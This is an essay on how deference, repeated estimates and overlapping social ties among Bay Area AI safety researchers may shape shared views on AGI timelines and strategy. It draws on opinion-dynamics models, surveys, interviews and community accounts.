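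People can't always tell whether they are deferring. A reader who replied to *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), a post on the EA community's forum, thought that technical explanations often serve as excuses to defer. The listener believes she is weighing the argument, but mostly she trusts the speaker. The speaker has also chosen which arguments to pass on, and may not know the best replies to them.

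### One estimate, several messengers

Suppose a forecaster publishes an estimate of 2030, and a researcher's housemate, colleague and funder all adopt it. The researcher's own estimate, before she talks to them, is 2040. If she hears 2030 from all three and gives the four figures equal weight, she moves to the middle of 2032. If she had known that all three got their figure from one forecaster, and had trusted him as much as herself, she would have moved only to 2035.

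A researcher may hear her own estimate repeated back to her. For example, she tells her housemate 2040, the housemate repeats it to a colleague, and the colleague mentions it to a funder. When the funder later tells her 2040, she takes it as confirmation and becomes more confident in the date she already had.

People can become much too confident when they hear one assessment repeated. Another reader of the same post suggested combining two people's probabilities by multiplying their odds. Suppose a researcher gives AGI by 2035 a 60% chance, or odds of 3 to 2. If an independent assessor also says 60%, the combined odds are 9 to 4, or 69%. If she hears 60% from three people and treats them as independent, she gets 81 to 16, or 84%. But if the three are repeating one assessment, they count as one person in the earlier formula for the effective size of a group, and the combined probability should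 be 69%.

The post's author suspected that this was happening on a large scale. Few of the people who reported timelines seemed to have worked them out themselves, so everyone might be treating views that came from "the same (e.g.) ten people" as independent. The author also worried that people who talked to each other most would converge on similar timelines without good reason.

People can copy each other's beliefs without having overlapping ties or even living in the same city. A reader who lived outside the Bay Area recalled hearing from more than a dozen people in 2018 that AI would soon pass a certain threshold. They believed it because smart people they trusted were saying so. The reader asked a couple of those people and traced the claim back through others to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The dozen people had contributed roughly one independent estimate between them, which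 turned out to be right about a year later.

Overlapping ties could make such chains harder to spot, because they create more short routes by which an estimate can return to someone who has already counted it. But housemates who work together also know a lot about whom each has been talking to, which could make the chains easier to spot. In one field study, economists followed real conversations and found that people avoided double counting, probably because they kept track of where each piece of information had started.

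### Averaging without correcting for repetition

The best-known model of people who fail to keep track comes from DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*. They gave the name persuasion bias to the failure to allow for repetition in what one hears. In the model, people talk in rounds. In each round, everyone replaces their estimate with a weighted average of the estimates they have just heard, including their own:

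new estimate of person i = sum over all j of (weight i gives to j) × (last estimate of j).

Each person's weights add up to 1 and stay the same from round to round. Averaging is sensible in the first round, when each estimate contains new information. Continuing to average in the same way is a mistake, because by the second round a housemate's estimate already includes one's own and those of everyone she listened to.

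According to DeMarzo and colleagues, it follows that a person's influence on the group depends on how well connected they are as well as how accurate they are, and that people's opinions on many separate questions come to lie along a single line, like the left-right political spectrum.

A small example shows how the line appears. A and B share one house, and C and D share another. Everyone gives a weight of 0.45 to each member of their own house, themselves included, and 0.05 to each member of the other house. They discuss how many years remain until AGI and how likely it is that alignment is very hard. After one round, A's timeline is 0.45 × 3 + 0.45 × 9 + 0.05 × 15 + 0.05 × 25 = 7.4 years. The other figures follow in the same way:

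| Person | House | Timeline, before | Timeline, after | Alignment very hard, before | Alignment very hard, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 years | 7.4 years | 0.2 | 0.47 |
| B | 1 | 9 years | 7.4 years | 0.8 | 0.47 |
| C | 2 | 15 years | 18.6 years | 0.3 | 0.23 |
| D | 2 | 25 years | 18.6 years | 0.1 | 0.23 |

Before the conversation, the correlation between the two sets of answers was about −0.39. Afterwards it was exactly −1, so a person's timeline fully predicted their view of alignment. The first house now combined short timelines with more worry about alignment. The short timelines had come mostly from A and the worry mostly from B, and nobody had given a reason why the two should go together.

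The direction of the correlation depends on the averages the two houses happened to start with. If C and D had begun with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the house with long timelines would have ended up more worried about alignment, and the correlation would have been +1. Answers to a third question, such as whether to seek a pause in AI development, would also divide by house, whatever the starting averages.

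The line appears after one round only because housemates give each other's estimates as much weight as their own. If each person gives a weight of 0.6 to their own estimate and 0.3 to their housemate's, the correlation reaches −0.83 after one round and −0.97 after two. Disagreements within a house fade quickly because housemates talk a lot, while the disagreement between the houses fades slowly. In larger groups, too, one division usually outlasts the others, and people's answers to every question end up differing mainly along that division.

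If the conversation continues with the original weights, the gap between the houses shrinks by a fifth each round, from 14 years at the start to 1.5 after ten rounds. By then everyone's estimates are close to 13 years and a probability of 0.35. The model therefore predicts eventual consensus, but for many rounds before that, a person's answer to one question predicts their answer to the other.

### Where overlap enters

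The model has one weight for each pair of people and no separate layers for different kinds of tie, so overlap matters only if it changes the weights. It plausibly does, because people who live and work together spend more hours talking to each other and have fewer left for anyone else. Suppose that the members of each house become colleagues, and that the weight within a house rises from 0.45 to 0.48 while the weight between houses falls from 0.05 to 0.02. The gap between the houses then shrinks by 8% a round, and after ten rounds it is about six years, compared with 1.5 years under the original weights. Overlap of this kind makes each house more uniform and keeps the houses' views apart for longer, which resembles the community's separate scenes more than one big bubble.

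Repetition itself may also make an opinion seem more widely held. In six experiments, Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) found that people who hear one group member repeat an opinion tend to think it is common in the group, even when they know that all the repetitions came from the same person. The researchers concluded that a familiar opinion comes to mind easily, and that people mistake this ease for popularity. Someone who hears about short timelines from her housemate at breakfast, at the office and at a party may think that most people around her agree, even though she knows she has heard from only one person.

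*Influential listeners* (Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues, 2012) tested persuasion bias in the laboratory. After repeated communication, participants had more influence if many others listened to them, but also if they listened to many others. A grantmaker or the host of a shared office, who hears from dozens of people a week, might therefore have more influence than the size of their audience suggests.

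### What the model leaves out

Real people hold on to their first opinions. *Consensus and Disagreement* (2023) compares simple averaging with a rule in which people always give some weight to their first opinion. When messages contain errors, opinions never settle under simple averaging, but they do settle if at least one person follows the second rule. If everyone in the two houses always gave a fifth of the weight to their first estimate, their timelines would settle at about 8.5, 9.7, 15.9 and 17.9 years. They would never agree, despite influencing each other a great deal, and the correlation between their views on the two questions would stay at about −0.84.

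*Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) studies people who form opinions one after another, and finds that the earliest have an undue effect on what the rest believe. Early published forecasts could have had the same effect on AI safety researchers.

People may also move away from a view because of who holds it. *Affective Polarization, Media Outlets, and Opinion Dynamics* (Della Lena, Merlino and Zenou, 2026) models people who conform to their own group and reject the views of the opposing one, while a media outlet that may be biased reaches both groups. Disagreement in this model can last indefinitely. A reader of the 2022 post on deference described something similar among people worried about AI, and called it "anti-deference". These people may become more confident that AGI is close if the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic, says that current methods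 cannot produce it.

The averaging rule also leaves out people's reasons for their beliefs. A person who expects AGI in two years may think alignment is harder because there is less time to work on it, and her two views will then be correlated even if she has never discussed them with anyone.

Outside the laboratory, opinions have not fit the prediction that they fall along a single line. Page (2020), in *Assessing the unidimensionality of political opinions*, examined French opinions on many issues just before a presidential election and found them far from one-dimensional. The correlation of −0.25 between timelines and risk among attendees of the 2026 summit on existential security is also far from −1. Averaging may move views towards a line, but other forces evidently counteract it.

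### Whose timelines people borrowed in 2022

*Deference on AI timelines* (2023) reports answers from 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong who were invited to say whose timelines they relied on. The answers were collected in October 2022. Each user named the people they deferred to most, second-most and third-most, and could name themselves.

The two most common answers were the respondent's own "inside view", another name for an independent impression, and Ajeya Cotra. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, had written Bio Anchors, a long report that forecast AI from comparisons with biology. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky formed a middle group, and everyone else was well behind. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but left the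 overall pattern the same.

The survey team also grouped these people, because it thought some of them relied on similar assumptions or arguments. Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Bio Anchors made up an "Open Philanthropy" cluster, Yudkowsky and MIRI made up another, and Kokotajlo was in one by himself. A respondent who named Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano would have appeared to consult three sources. But Cotra worked for the organisation Karnofsky had led, and Christiano had advised it and been Karnofsky's housemate. The three could still have reached their views separately, but they had ample opportunity to discuss them with each other.

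Anyone who saw the announcement could take part, so the sample probably doesn't represent forum users, let alone safety researchers in Berkeley. Respondents ranked names but weren't asked how much weight they gave each one. They also had to decide how much checking a view needed before it counted as an independent impression rather than deference. One reader suspected that people with inside views were keener to respond because having one is "cool", and another suggested that the results showed whom people *claim* to defer to.

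One participant's later comment supports that suspicion. They thought they had probably answered "inside view", though they could not remember, and doubted that the description was accurate. They said they had been confused, had some disagreements with other people's methods, and had picked up intuitions by "hanging around a group of people". They felt that Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had reached them through the people around them, although they would have given those forecasts less weight if they had been seeing them for the first time. This is only one person's recollection, but it suggests that the survey may have undercounted deference.

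Even modest deference to one forecaster can matter a great deal if it is widespread. Golub (2025), in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, considers a large group whose members start with independent estimates that are right on average and then repeatedly average them. The group arrives at the truth only if no one person's starting estimate keeps a fixed share of the final consensus as the group grows. Suppose everyone else gives one forecaster a tenth of their weight, while she gives nine tenths to herself and spreads the rest over the others. Her share of the final consensus, s, must satisfy s = 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s), so s is one half. Her first estimate would count for as much as everybody else's combined, whatever the group's size, so the condition would fail.

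### The forecasters' own deference

The people at the top of the list did not all agree. *AI Timelines*, a dialogue published in November 2023, gives three forecasters' median estimates of how long it would be until AI could automate 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo said 4 years, Cotra 13 and Ege Erdil of Epoch 40. Each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the question and they knew each other's arguments, but any averaging of the kind the model assumes had still left their estimates far apart.

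About a year later, Cotra commented that her timelines had become substantially shorter, mainly because of results from tests she had funded of AI agents on tasks that take experts up to a few hours. She had expected AI to master these tasks in two to three years, but it was on course to do so in about half that time. She also wrote that she now deferred heavily on timelines to engineers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and at Redwood Research. She thought they understood the conceptual arguments as well as she did and had far more practical experience with the latest systems.

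A reader who had relied on Cotra since 2022 would then have been relying partly on those engineers without knowing it, and one who listened to both would have counted some of the engineers' judgements twice. Readers could correct for this only because Cotra stated her sources. She was less specific about her source on one point. AI agents were still of little use to her personally, and she wondered whether their high test scores would translate into real work, but she was "largely deferring to the consensus in my local social circle" that this was not a big problem. Nobody outside that circle can tell how many people in it had looked into the question.

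Some forecasters try to publish estimates that don't defer to other people's views. In 2026 one of them gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, and explained that this was close to his or her view before deferring to others. The forecaster wanted to avoid a deference cascade, in which people adjust their estimates toward others that have already been adjusted in the same way. Taking other experts into account would have slightly widened the forecaster's range of dates and moved the middle of it later. The forecaster admitted that the original view was not fully independent either, because it had come from talking to many people.

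### When discussion helps a group

Deference is often sensible, because hardly anyone has time to investigate every question. Someone who has just moved into AI safety from biology would be foolish to ignore people who have tested AI models for years. In the averaging model, people who were fully rational and allowed for repetition would learn the truth after a limited number of rounds of conversation, so talking itself is not the source of the problem.

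Experiments on groups have produced conflicting results on whether ordinary people, who are not fully rational, gain from hearing each other's estimates. For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues recruited 144 students in Zurich and ran 12 sessions of 12 students each. The students answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had in 2006, and gave five estimates in a row for each. For two of the questions they saw nobody else's answers, for two they saw the group's average after each round, and for two they saw everyone's answers. The researchers paid them for accuracy and gave no reward for agreeing.

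When the students could see other answers, their estimates moved much closer together and they became more confident, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The truth also tended to end up near the edge of the group's range, so an outsider asking for advice would have found the answers tightly clustered around the wrong value.

The individual students nevertheless gained. The squared error of a group's average answer equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their answers. If the answers become less varied and the group's error stays the same, the average member must have become more accurate. Suppose AGI will arrive in 2035, and two forecasters say 2031 and 2041. Their average is one year too late, and their mean squared error is 26. If each moves halfway towards the average, they say mid-2033 and mid-2038, and the mean squared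 error falls to 7.25. Both forecasters are more accurate for having listened, but their average is still 2036, so an outsider learns nothing new and sees a narrower range.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They randomly assigned about 1,360 people, in groups of 40, to one of three conditions. In decentralised networks everyone had the same number of contacts, in centralised networks one person had far more than the rest, and in the control condition people answered alone. Decentralised groups' estimates became more accurate even as they became more alike. Centralised groups tended to follow the best-connected person, and their error was more likely to grow.

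The improvement depends on who changes their mind. People whose first answers were more accurate tended to revise them less. Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 90, 100 and 170, for an average of 120. If only the third person moves, halfway to that average, the average falls to about 112. If the third person is at the centre of the network and the other two move halfway towards 170, the average rises to 145. The group's answer would have improved if the central person had been the one who guessed 100.

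The shape of the network can't fully explain why the two experiments differ, because nobody in Zurich was at the centre either. The starting guesses may be part of the reason. According to *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022), the distribution of people's first estimates affects whether influence helps or harms. Most of the Zurich students guessed too low, and a few guessed far too high. Zurich had 10,067 new immigrants, for example, but the ordinary average of the guesses was 26,773. The geometric mean, which is less sensitive to extreme guesses, was 8,178. Lorenz and colleagues measured the group's accuracy by the geometric mean but showed students the ordinary average, which may have pulled low guesses up towards the truth. They recorded a slight fall in the group's error, mostly when students saw averages.

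Timelines can be lopsided in the same way. The ordinary average of the 4, 13 and 40 years in the 2023 dialogue is 19 years, but the geometric mean is just under 13. A housemate who averaged the three forecasts could arrive at either figure, depending on which kind of average she used.

The 2022 survey suggests that a few people were central to discussion of timelines. If so, how much the wider community gained from talking depended heavily on how accurate those people were. The comparison with the experiments is loose, since safety researchers exchange arguments as well as numbers, and nobody yet knows the right answer. The Zurich students also sat in separate cubicles and answered anonymously, so they could stick to an unpopular estimate without risking a friendship, their housing or a grant.

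## The cost of disagreeing with people who fill several roles

Suppose a researcher begins to doubt that the AI company where her housemate works is making the world any safer. The housemate is also a close friend, and the two of them are writing a paper together. If she tells him what she thinks and he takes it badly, she could lose a home, a friend and a co-author in one evening. Risks of this kind could make a community look more united than it is. The argument has four steps:

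1. Disagreeing with someone can damage the relationship.
2. If one relationship covers home, friendship and work, the damage can spread to all of them.
3. People see this coming.
4. So they keep their disagreement to themselves, or they avoid thinking about the question.

### How much is at stake

Everyone risks something by disagreeing with a friend, so only the second step depends on overlapping ties. Suppose that whenever the researcher voices her doubts to someone, there is a 5% chance that the relationship ends. She might depend on three people, one each for home, friendship and work, or on one person for all three. If she tells everyone she depends on, she loses 0.15 roles on average in either case, but the risks differ:

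| | Three people with one role each | One person with three roles |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing at least one role | 14.3% | 5% |
| Chance of losing all three | 0.0125% | 5% |

Overlap makes it less likely that she loses anything, but 400 times as likely that she loses everything. Losing everything at once is worse than three separate losses, because someone who has lost only her job still has a home, and friends who can help her find another job. She may also put all three at risk by raising her doubts with one person, her housemate, whereas raising them with someone who is just a colleague would risk only her job.

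The 5% may not apply equally to both kinds of relationship. *Multiplex Ties* (Gong, 2017) cites research finding that newly promoted professionals were less likely to lose a contact if they had several kinds of tie to that person. If a relationship with three roles is less than a third as likely to end, people lose less on average by disagreeing with someone who fills all three than with someone who is only a colleague. Friends who share a lease have good reasons to make up after an argument, but also to avoid one, so some of these relationships may have lasted because people didn't voice their disagreements.

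People seem to anticipate such costs. The sociologist Mario Small analysed an online survey of 2,000 American adults, half of whom recalled the last time they had discussed something important to them. According to Harvard Magazine's *The people in whom we confide often are not family and friends* (2014), 45% of the people they had talked to were not personally important to them. One of Small's explanations is that people care more about the opinions of those they are close to. Another is that Amy won't tell Bob something because Bob might tell Charles. Amy has more reason to worry about this if Bob and Charles share a house and an employer.

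Small, Brant and Fekete (2024), in *The Avoidance of Strong Ties*, found that adults with personal difficulties were as likely to avoid close friends and family as to talk to them. They mostly avoided people without reflecting on it, and whom they avoided depended on the topic. A researcher might similarly discuss anything with her housemate except his employer. However, Society Today's *When Talking Is Tough*, a summary of the same study, reports that people avoided each other less in denser networks and longer relationships. People in a close-knit place like Berkeley may therefore not be especially guarded, although the study covered personal troubles rather than opinions about AI.

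### Hidden views and changed views

People who hide their views still hold them, so silence cannot explain agreement that turns up in anonymous surveys. Suppose ten researchers share an office, and six expect AGI by 2030 while four think it is decades away. If three of the four say nothing, a visitor hears six people on one side and one on the other, which is 86% agreement when the true figure is 60%. An anonymous poll would reveal the views of the other three.

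Avoiding a question is harder to detect. Someone who has never let herself think about whether AGI is decades away may give the office's usual date even in an anonymous poll, because she hasn't formed her own estimate. Silence can also change other people's minds. A newcomer who assumes the six-to-one split reflects what people privately believe has good reason to move towards the majority, and if she does, private beliefs in the office become more uniform too.

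### Interviews in Berkeley

In February 2023 a visitor to Berkeley asked people there what they found hard to say or to think about clearly. The visitor formally interviewed fewer than ten people and talked more casually with about 30, most of whom had some involvement in AI alignment. The visitor then turned the experiences of around ten of them into short anonymous stories, using names from Shakespeare. The stories came out months later, each with a note on whether the person still stood by it.

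A man called Fang wanted to ask whether effective altruism was bad and whether work on AI alignment had done more harm than good. Most of his friends and colleagues belonged to the movement, and he feared that if he decided his calling lay elsewhere, they would stay only superficially in touch and he would have to start again. He noticed that he flinched from the question, disliked this about himself, and was trying to make friends outside the movement. He still fully endorsed this account when it was published.

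Taurus had doubts about a deal in which Google provided Anthropic with cloud computing. He didn't mention them to his friends at Anthropic, partly because they might wonder whether he was still on their side and partly because he might apply for a job there. Othello thought a friend's work at an AI company might turn out to be insignificant or might help to end civilisation. He said nothing because it would be awkward, he could be wrong, and he feared harming the friendship.

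Othello endorsed his story more strongly by the time it appeared. Taurus came to endorse his less, particularly for friends, but stood by it for more distant acquaintances. If the cost of disagreement rises with the number of roles a person fills, Taurus should have found it easier to be frank with acquaintances than with friends. His revised view suggests that trust between friends can outweigh the larger stakes of disagreeing with them.

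Thurio had left a job as an alignment researcher at an AI organisation where he thought the management was terrible. When people asked about it, he spoke mildly of poor leadership. He didn't want to exaggerate, but he also didn't want former colleagues to hear that he had criticised them, since he doubted he could find equally valuable work outside EA. He too later endorsed his story less strongly. His caution came more from the small number of employers than from any one person filling several roles, so it could have arisen even if he had lived and socialised elsewhere.

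Richard's endorsement hadn't changed, but he didn't know how much to believe of what other people told him. When he asked about their career decisions, they gave him arguments about the work and seemed to play down their social reasons. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Ben Pace recounted a similar difficulty that a user of the offices had. This person often couldn't tell whether newcomers were interested in some research or wanted to learn how the community handed out rewards, because newcomers asked much the same questions either way.

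The stories are weak evidence of how common any of this is. The visitor asked directly about social pressure and alienation, which invited complaints, and chose some stories because they were surprising. The visitor also filled gaps with guesses and relied on participants to correct them, but some participants barely commented. One reader, who had worked in Berkeley for up to six weeks at a time, thought the stories accurately reflected the range of what people there felt. At almost all of the reader's Bay Area social events, more than a quarter of the guests worked in the reader's office. That had not happened during similar work in Boston, Oxford and Washington.

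Many researchers could be in Taurus's or Othello's position. Transformer reported that it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or partners in their own office or at a leading AI company. Its interviewees said researchers generally handled the resulting tensions in good faith.

None of these five men described hiding a forecast of when AGI would arrive. Apart from Richard, they all withheld or avoided criticism of an employer, a company or the movement itself. In another story, a man called Cato complained that people in the community harshly criticized new ideas before anyone could develop them. So the community does not seem to lack criticism of ideas, and its best-known members, such as Yudkowsky and Christiano, have disagreed in public for years. The risks of dissent may therefore explain agreement about strategy, especially about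 working with AI companies, better than they explain agreement about timelines.

The doubts that people keep to themselves for this reason are mostly weak ones. Taurus said he would not hesitate to tell his friends if he were sure they worked for a bad company. But weak doubts can add up if people have them for different reasons. Suppose five friends each think there is a 20% chance that a company does more harm than good, which is odds of 1 to 4. Each then notices something different that multiplies the odds by 1.5 and raises the estimate to 27%, which is still too low for them to risk an argument. If they told each other what they had noticed, and nobody had noticed anything in the company's favour, they would multiply the odds by 1.5 five times and arrive at 65%.

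### Habryka's account

In October 2022, Oliver Habryka, who led Lightcone, wrote in a list of worries that many people in AI alignment had told him they found it hard to think clearly in their social environment. Many said their thinking had improved after they left Berkeley or got some distance from the core of the community. Habryka later published the list with the reasons for closing Lightcone's offices.

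When a reader asked why, Habryka blamed a status hierarchy in which the stakes were high and the rules unclear. He felt that he had to adopt certain views and show "good judgement" to operate within it. He thought the pressure had grown since the collapse of FTX, because money was scarcer and more projects were at risk.

Habryka had doubts about this evidence. He didn't know whether people who left did better work. He also suspected that some of his gloom came from watching his social world become more professional and lose things he had liked. He knew that people in that position often find elaborate reasons for preferring the old ways. People who were already disillusioned with the community may also have been more likely to leave and to say that leaving helped.

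Habryka was more concrete about requests to censor LessWrong. Several influential people had asked him to delete posts or warn their authors. The topics included whether OpenAI took alignment seriously, gene drives against malaria, and the enhancement of human intelligence. None of them had first posted a comment arguing against what they wanted removed. Habryka thought they were usually worried about reputation. If so, some of the pressure on what people say comes from concern about how the community looks to outsiders, and doesn't depend on people in Berkeley sharing houses.

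But Habryka wrote all this to the users of his own offices and then published it. He criticised Anthropic's strategy for relying too much on trust in its leaders. He also thought, with a lot of uncertainty, that the world would be better without any of the three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Several readers thanked him, and one praised him for changing his organisation's course. The community evidently rewards some criticism of itself, at least from someone of his standing. Habryka ran the offices, whereas a junior researcher with a free desk there had to keep the host happy. Lightcone's staff later said that charging for space at Lighthaven had made the social dynamics much less "sycophantic".

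### A dispute about MIRI

Jessica Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she wrote that she and many others had spent most of their social lives within the community. One of her most important friendships was with a housemate and had formed around an interest in psychological self-improvement, which was also a major focus at MIRI and CFAR. She concluded that there was little separation between work and the rest of life, which she said had advantages as well as disadvantages.

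MIRI's leaders had come to expect AGI soon. Taylor disagreed, and she recalled people putting a lot of effort into convincing her. Someone in the community told her that if she thought AGI was far off, she must believe she was better than Yudkowsky at judging how to reason. She was also afraid to write anything even slightly critical of the community's institutions.

She once wanted to publish an estimate of when AI would arrive, but people discouraged her, saying that open discussion among rationalists would bring AI sooner. The episode shows how a forecast can go unpublished, but it is not clear that overlapping ties had much to do with it, since strangers who shared that fear could have given her the same advice.

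A former colleague who was at MIRI for nearly all of the same period confirmed that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had sharply shortened their timelines and had repeatedly tried to persuade Taylor and others. The colleague saw nothing sinister in this, because the two men sincerely believed AGI might be near, and if they were right, the team would do better if everyone took the possibility seriously. But the colleague did not recall a rule Taylor described against researchers asking each other about their projects.

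The colleague's own timelines had not changed, and this person would not have been surprised whether or not AGI arrived soon. The colleague had also kept up with family and with friends from social dancing, although it would have been easiest to befriend only people connected with work. So two researchers at the same small institute, under pressure from the same leaders, both kept their own views on timelines. The pressure affected what Taylor published more than what she believed. Neither can speak for colleagues who changed their minds and stayed.

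Most of the public argument was about other parts of Taylor's post. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied that she had left out important context, and that the worst of what she described had causes other than MIRI and CFAR. In a follow-up two months later, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), Taylor disputed his explanation. She also reported that her post had fallen from above 200 votes before his reply to 61, while his reply had reached 382. She inferred that readers thought he had discredited her.

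Taylor's post earned more than 200 points before its score fell, when readers already knew that it criticised two of the community's central institutions. The final score alone doesn't show that the community punishes critics, because people may have turned against her either for breaking ranks or because they found Alexander's account more convincing. Taylor also wrote that she was not sorry to have chosen MIRI over Google or academia.

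### Allies who might cost friends

Fear of social consequences could also limit whom the community is willing to work with. One critic of what they call the Berkeley bubble argued that people worried about AI have natural allies among classical liberals and conservatives who care about the rule of law, because both groups distrust new and unaccountable power. The critic wrote that in many circles around Berkeley, treating such people as equals is "a good way to lose friends, grants, and status". If that is true, people whose friends also influence their funding would have several reasons to avoid these alliances, and the community would consider a narrower range of strategies.

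The critic called the essay an outside view based on public discussion and a little personal experience, and expected exceptions. Its main evidence is a public discussion of where an organisation should move. In about 160 comments, people considered walks, food delivery, ticks and mosquitoes, but hardly anyone asked which kinds of people they would never meet in each place. That suggests a lack of interest in political outsiders more than a fear of befriending them. The essay gives no example of anyone who lost a friend or a grant in this way. The critic also credits Soares with trying to take the Republican politician J.D. Vance seriously when Soares's own friends distrusted Vance.

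### Groups that supplied everything

People should have the most to lose by disagreeing in a small group whose members get nearly everything from one another. For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Ozy Brennan interviewed ten people who had been involved with such groups on the edges of the rationalist community. At one of them, Leverage Research, the researchers lived together to save money and mostly socialised and dated within the group. The organisation provided their meals and transport and handled their post. They often lost touch with people outside the group, and some felt helpless in the wider world after they left.

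People tend to judge whether a belief is reasonable by checking with those around them. Brennan's interviewees stressed that if the only people nearby are four others who already hold the belief, it can seem that everyone does. Outsiders sometimes made this worse. When other rationalists disapproved of a group, its members had to defend their work at parties, so they went to fewer and heard fewer outside opinions.

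However, Leverage's research groups turned out very differently from one another, and some "stayed basically normal to the end". They had the same employer and housing arrangements, so these cannot explain why only some groups broke down. Groups with a practical goal tended to do better than those whose members spent many hours analysing each other's minds. Most of the interviewees thought that the groups' beliefs were the main cause of their problems, and that isolation made those problems worse.

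Overlapping ties were evidently not enough to make a group go wrong. Benton House, the first rationalist group house, also combined a home, friends and a shared mission, and its former residents remembered learning to drive, getting a first programming job and playing games about forecasting. One had arrived depressed, lonely and unemployed, and said living there had lifted his mood and got him working.

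The ability to leave seems to have mattered more. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many former members of such groups, told Brennan that people can have very good or very bad experiences in the same organisation, and that a major difference is whether they feel secure enough to push back or leave. Brennan advises people to keep their work and housing separate, and to have several friends who aren't rationalists.

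Most safety researchers in the Bay Area are much less confined than Leverage's staff were. They can usually change employer without leaving Berkeley, and many have friends at several organisations. Those most like Leverage's staff are people whose room, visa or income depends on a single group, such as newcomers on short fellowships. Brennan's article is an example of open criticism by someone with overlapping ties. Brennan is a rationalist whose interviewees included former partners, former clients and the father of a friend of Brennan's child.

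### When friends can be frank

Close ties can also make criticism easier. Someone who trusts a friend's motives is less likely to hear a hard question about her research as an attack, and she may show the friend a half-finished argument she would hide from a stranger. Management researchers have studied friendships between colleagues, but mostly to see how they affect performance. Jessica Methot and colleagues, for example, surveyed 168 employees of a large insurance company in the south-eastern United States and asked their supervisors to rate their work. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Are workplace friendships good for business* lists "candid personal feedback" among the benefits of such friendships, along with emotional support and help with career plans.

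In a second study, people with many friends at work performed better but felt more obligated and exhausted, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Mixed Blessing of Workplace Friendships*. A researcher who feels obligated to a friend might read the friend's draft more carefully than anyone else would, or might go easy on it. Performance ratings don't show which is more common. The findings also may not apply to AI safety researchers, because an insurance company's staff don't usually have to decide whether a friend's job endangers humanity.

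People may also be able to get frank advice without mixing their roles. Gong ran online experiments on how people share knowledge with colleagues, friends, and colleagues who are also friends. In some situations, a tie with a single role worked about as well as one with both, if it suited the purpose. If the same holds for research, a colleague with a different circle of friends could be as useful a critic as one who is also a housemate, and would risk less by being blunt.

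One user of the Lightcone Offices, who had been there for a summer with MATS, estimated that talking to so many alignment researchers made learning more than three times as fast as in a place with no others. That is a strong argument for putting alignment researchers in the same building, but it doesn't show whether they also need to share homes, friends and funders.

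## Telling influence apart from selection and shared evidence

A complete map of the Bay Area's ties and views might show that connected people agree about AI, but it would not show why. A tie may have changed someone's view (social influence), people may have chosen each other because they already agreed (selection), or the same facts may have changed people's views independently (shared evidence). All three can be true at once. Critics who say that overlapping ties produce the agreement are claiming influence, so they have to show that selection and shared evidence don't account for all of it.

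### Two housemates who both say 2030

Maya and Leo are imaginary AI safety researchers who moved into the same Berkeley house in 2025. In a survey at the end of 2026, both say they expect AGI in 2030. Any of these histories could have produced their answers:

| Explanation | Maya in 2024 | Leo in 2024 | Both in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence: Leo persuades Maya | 2045 | 2030 | 2030 |
| Selection: they share a house because they agree | 2030 | 2030 | 2030 |
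| Shared evidence: new models surprise them both | 2045 | 2040 | 2030 |

The survey records only the last column, which is the same in every row. Surveying more pairs of housemates in 2026 would not help, because influence, selection or shared evidence could still explain each pair's answers.

The economist Charles Manski called a version of this difficulty the reflection problem. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), he compared it to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same moment. Someone who knew nothing about optics could not tell, however long they watched, whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or something else moves both.

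Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, stated the problem as an equation. Applied to timelines, it says that

a person's expected answer = β × (average answer in their group) + (the part due to their own background),

where β measures the group's influence. Imagine a house of engineers who expect AGI in 4 years on average and a house of economists who expect it in 20. If β is 0, the engineers' background accounts for all 4 years and the economists' for all 20. If β is 0.5, background accounts for 2 and 10 years, and the house average supplies the rest, since 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4 and 0.5 × 20 + 10 = 20. Both values of β fit the answers perfectly.

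An analyst could tell the two values apart in a house with equal numbers of engineers and economists. With no influence, the engineers would still say 4 years and the economists 20. With β = 0.5, the engineers would say 8 and the economists 16. Manski showed more generally that the group's effect can be estimated only if people's backgrounds are related to their groups, but not too closely. The analyst also has to know which group matters to each person, because it can't be inferred from their answers. Maya might pay more attention to LessWrong than to anyone in her house.

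### Friends who share an unrecorded trait

The mixed house works as a test only if engineers who choose to live with economists are otherwise like engineers who don't. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed how much depends on such assumptions. They began by asking, as parents ask children, whether you would jump off a bridge if your friend did. A boy might jump because his friend inspired him, because the two became friends through a shared love of thrills, or because they are both standing on a bridge that is falling down.

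Their main result concerns selection on a trait that nobody recorded. Perhaps Maya and Leo became friends because both take benchmark scores very seriously. When scores jump, Leo reads the results in March and shortens his timelines. Maya is busy until August, then reads the same results and shortens hers. Leo's view in the spring predicts Maya's in the autumn, although he never mentioned it to her. His earlier view is a clue to how much he trusts benchmarks, and therefore to how much his friend does, which helps predict her later view.

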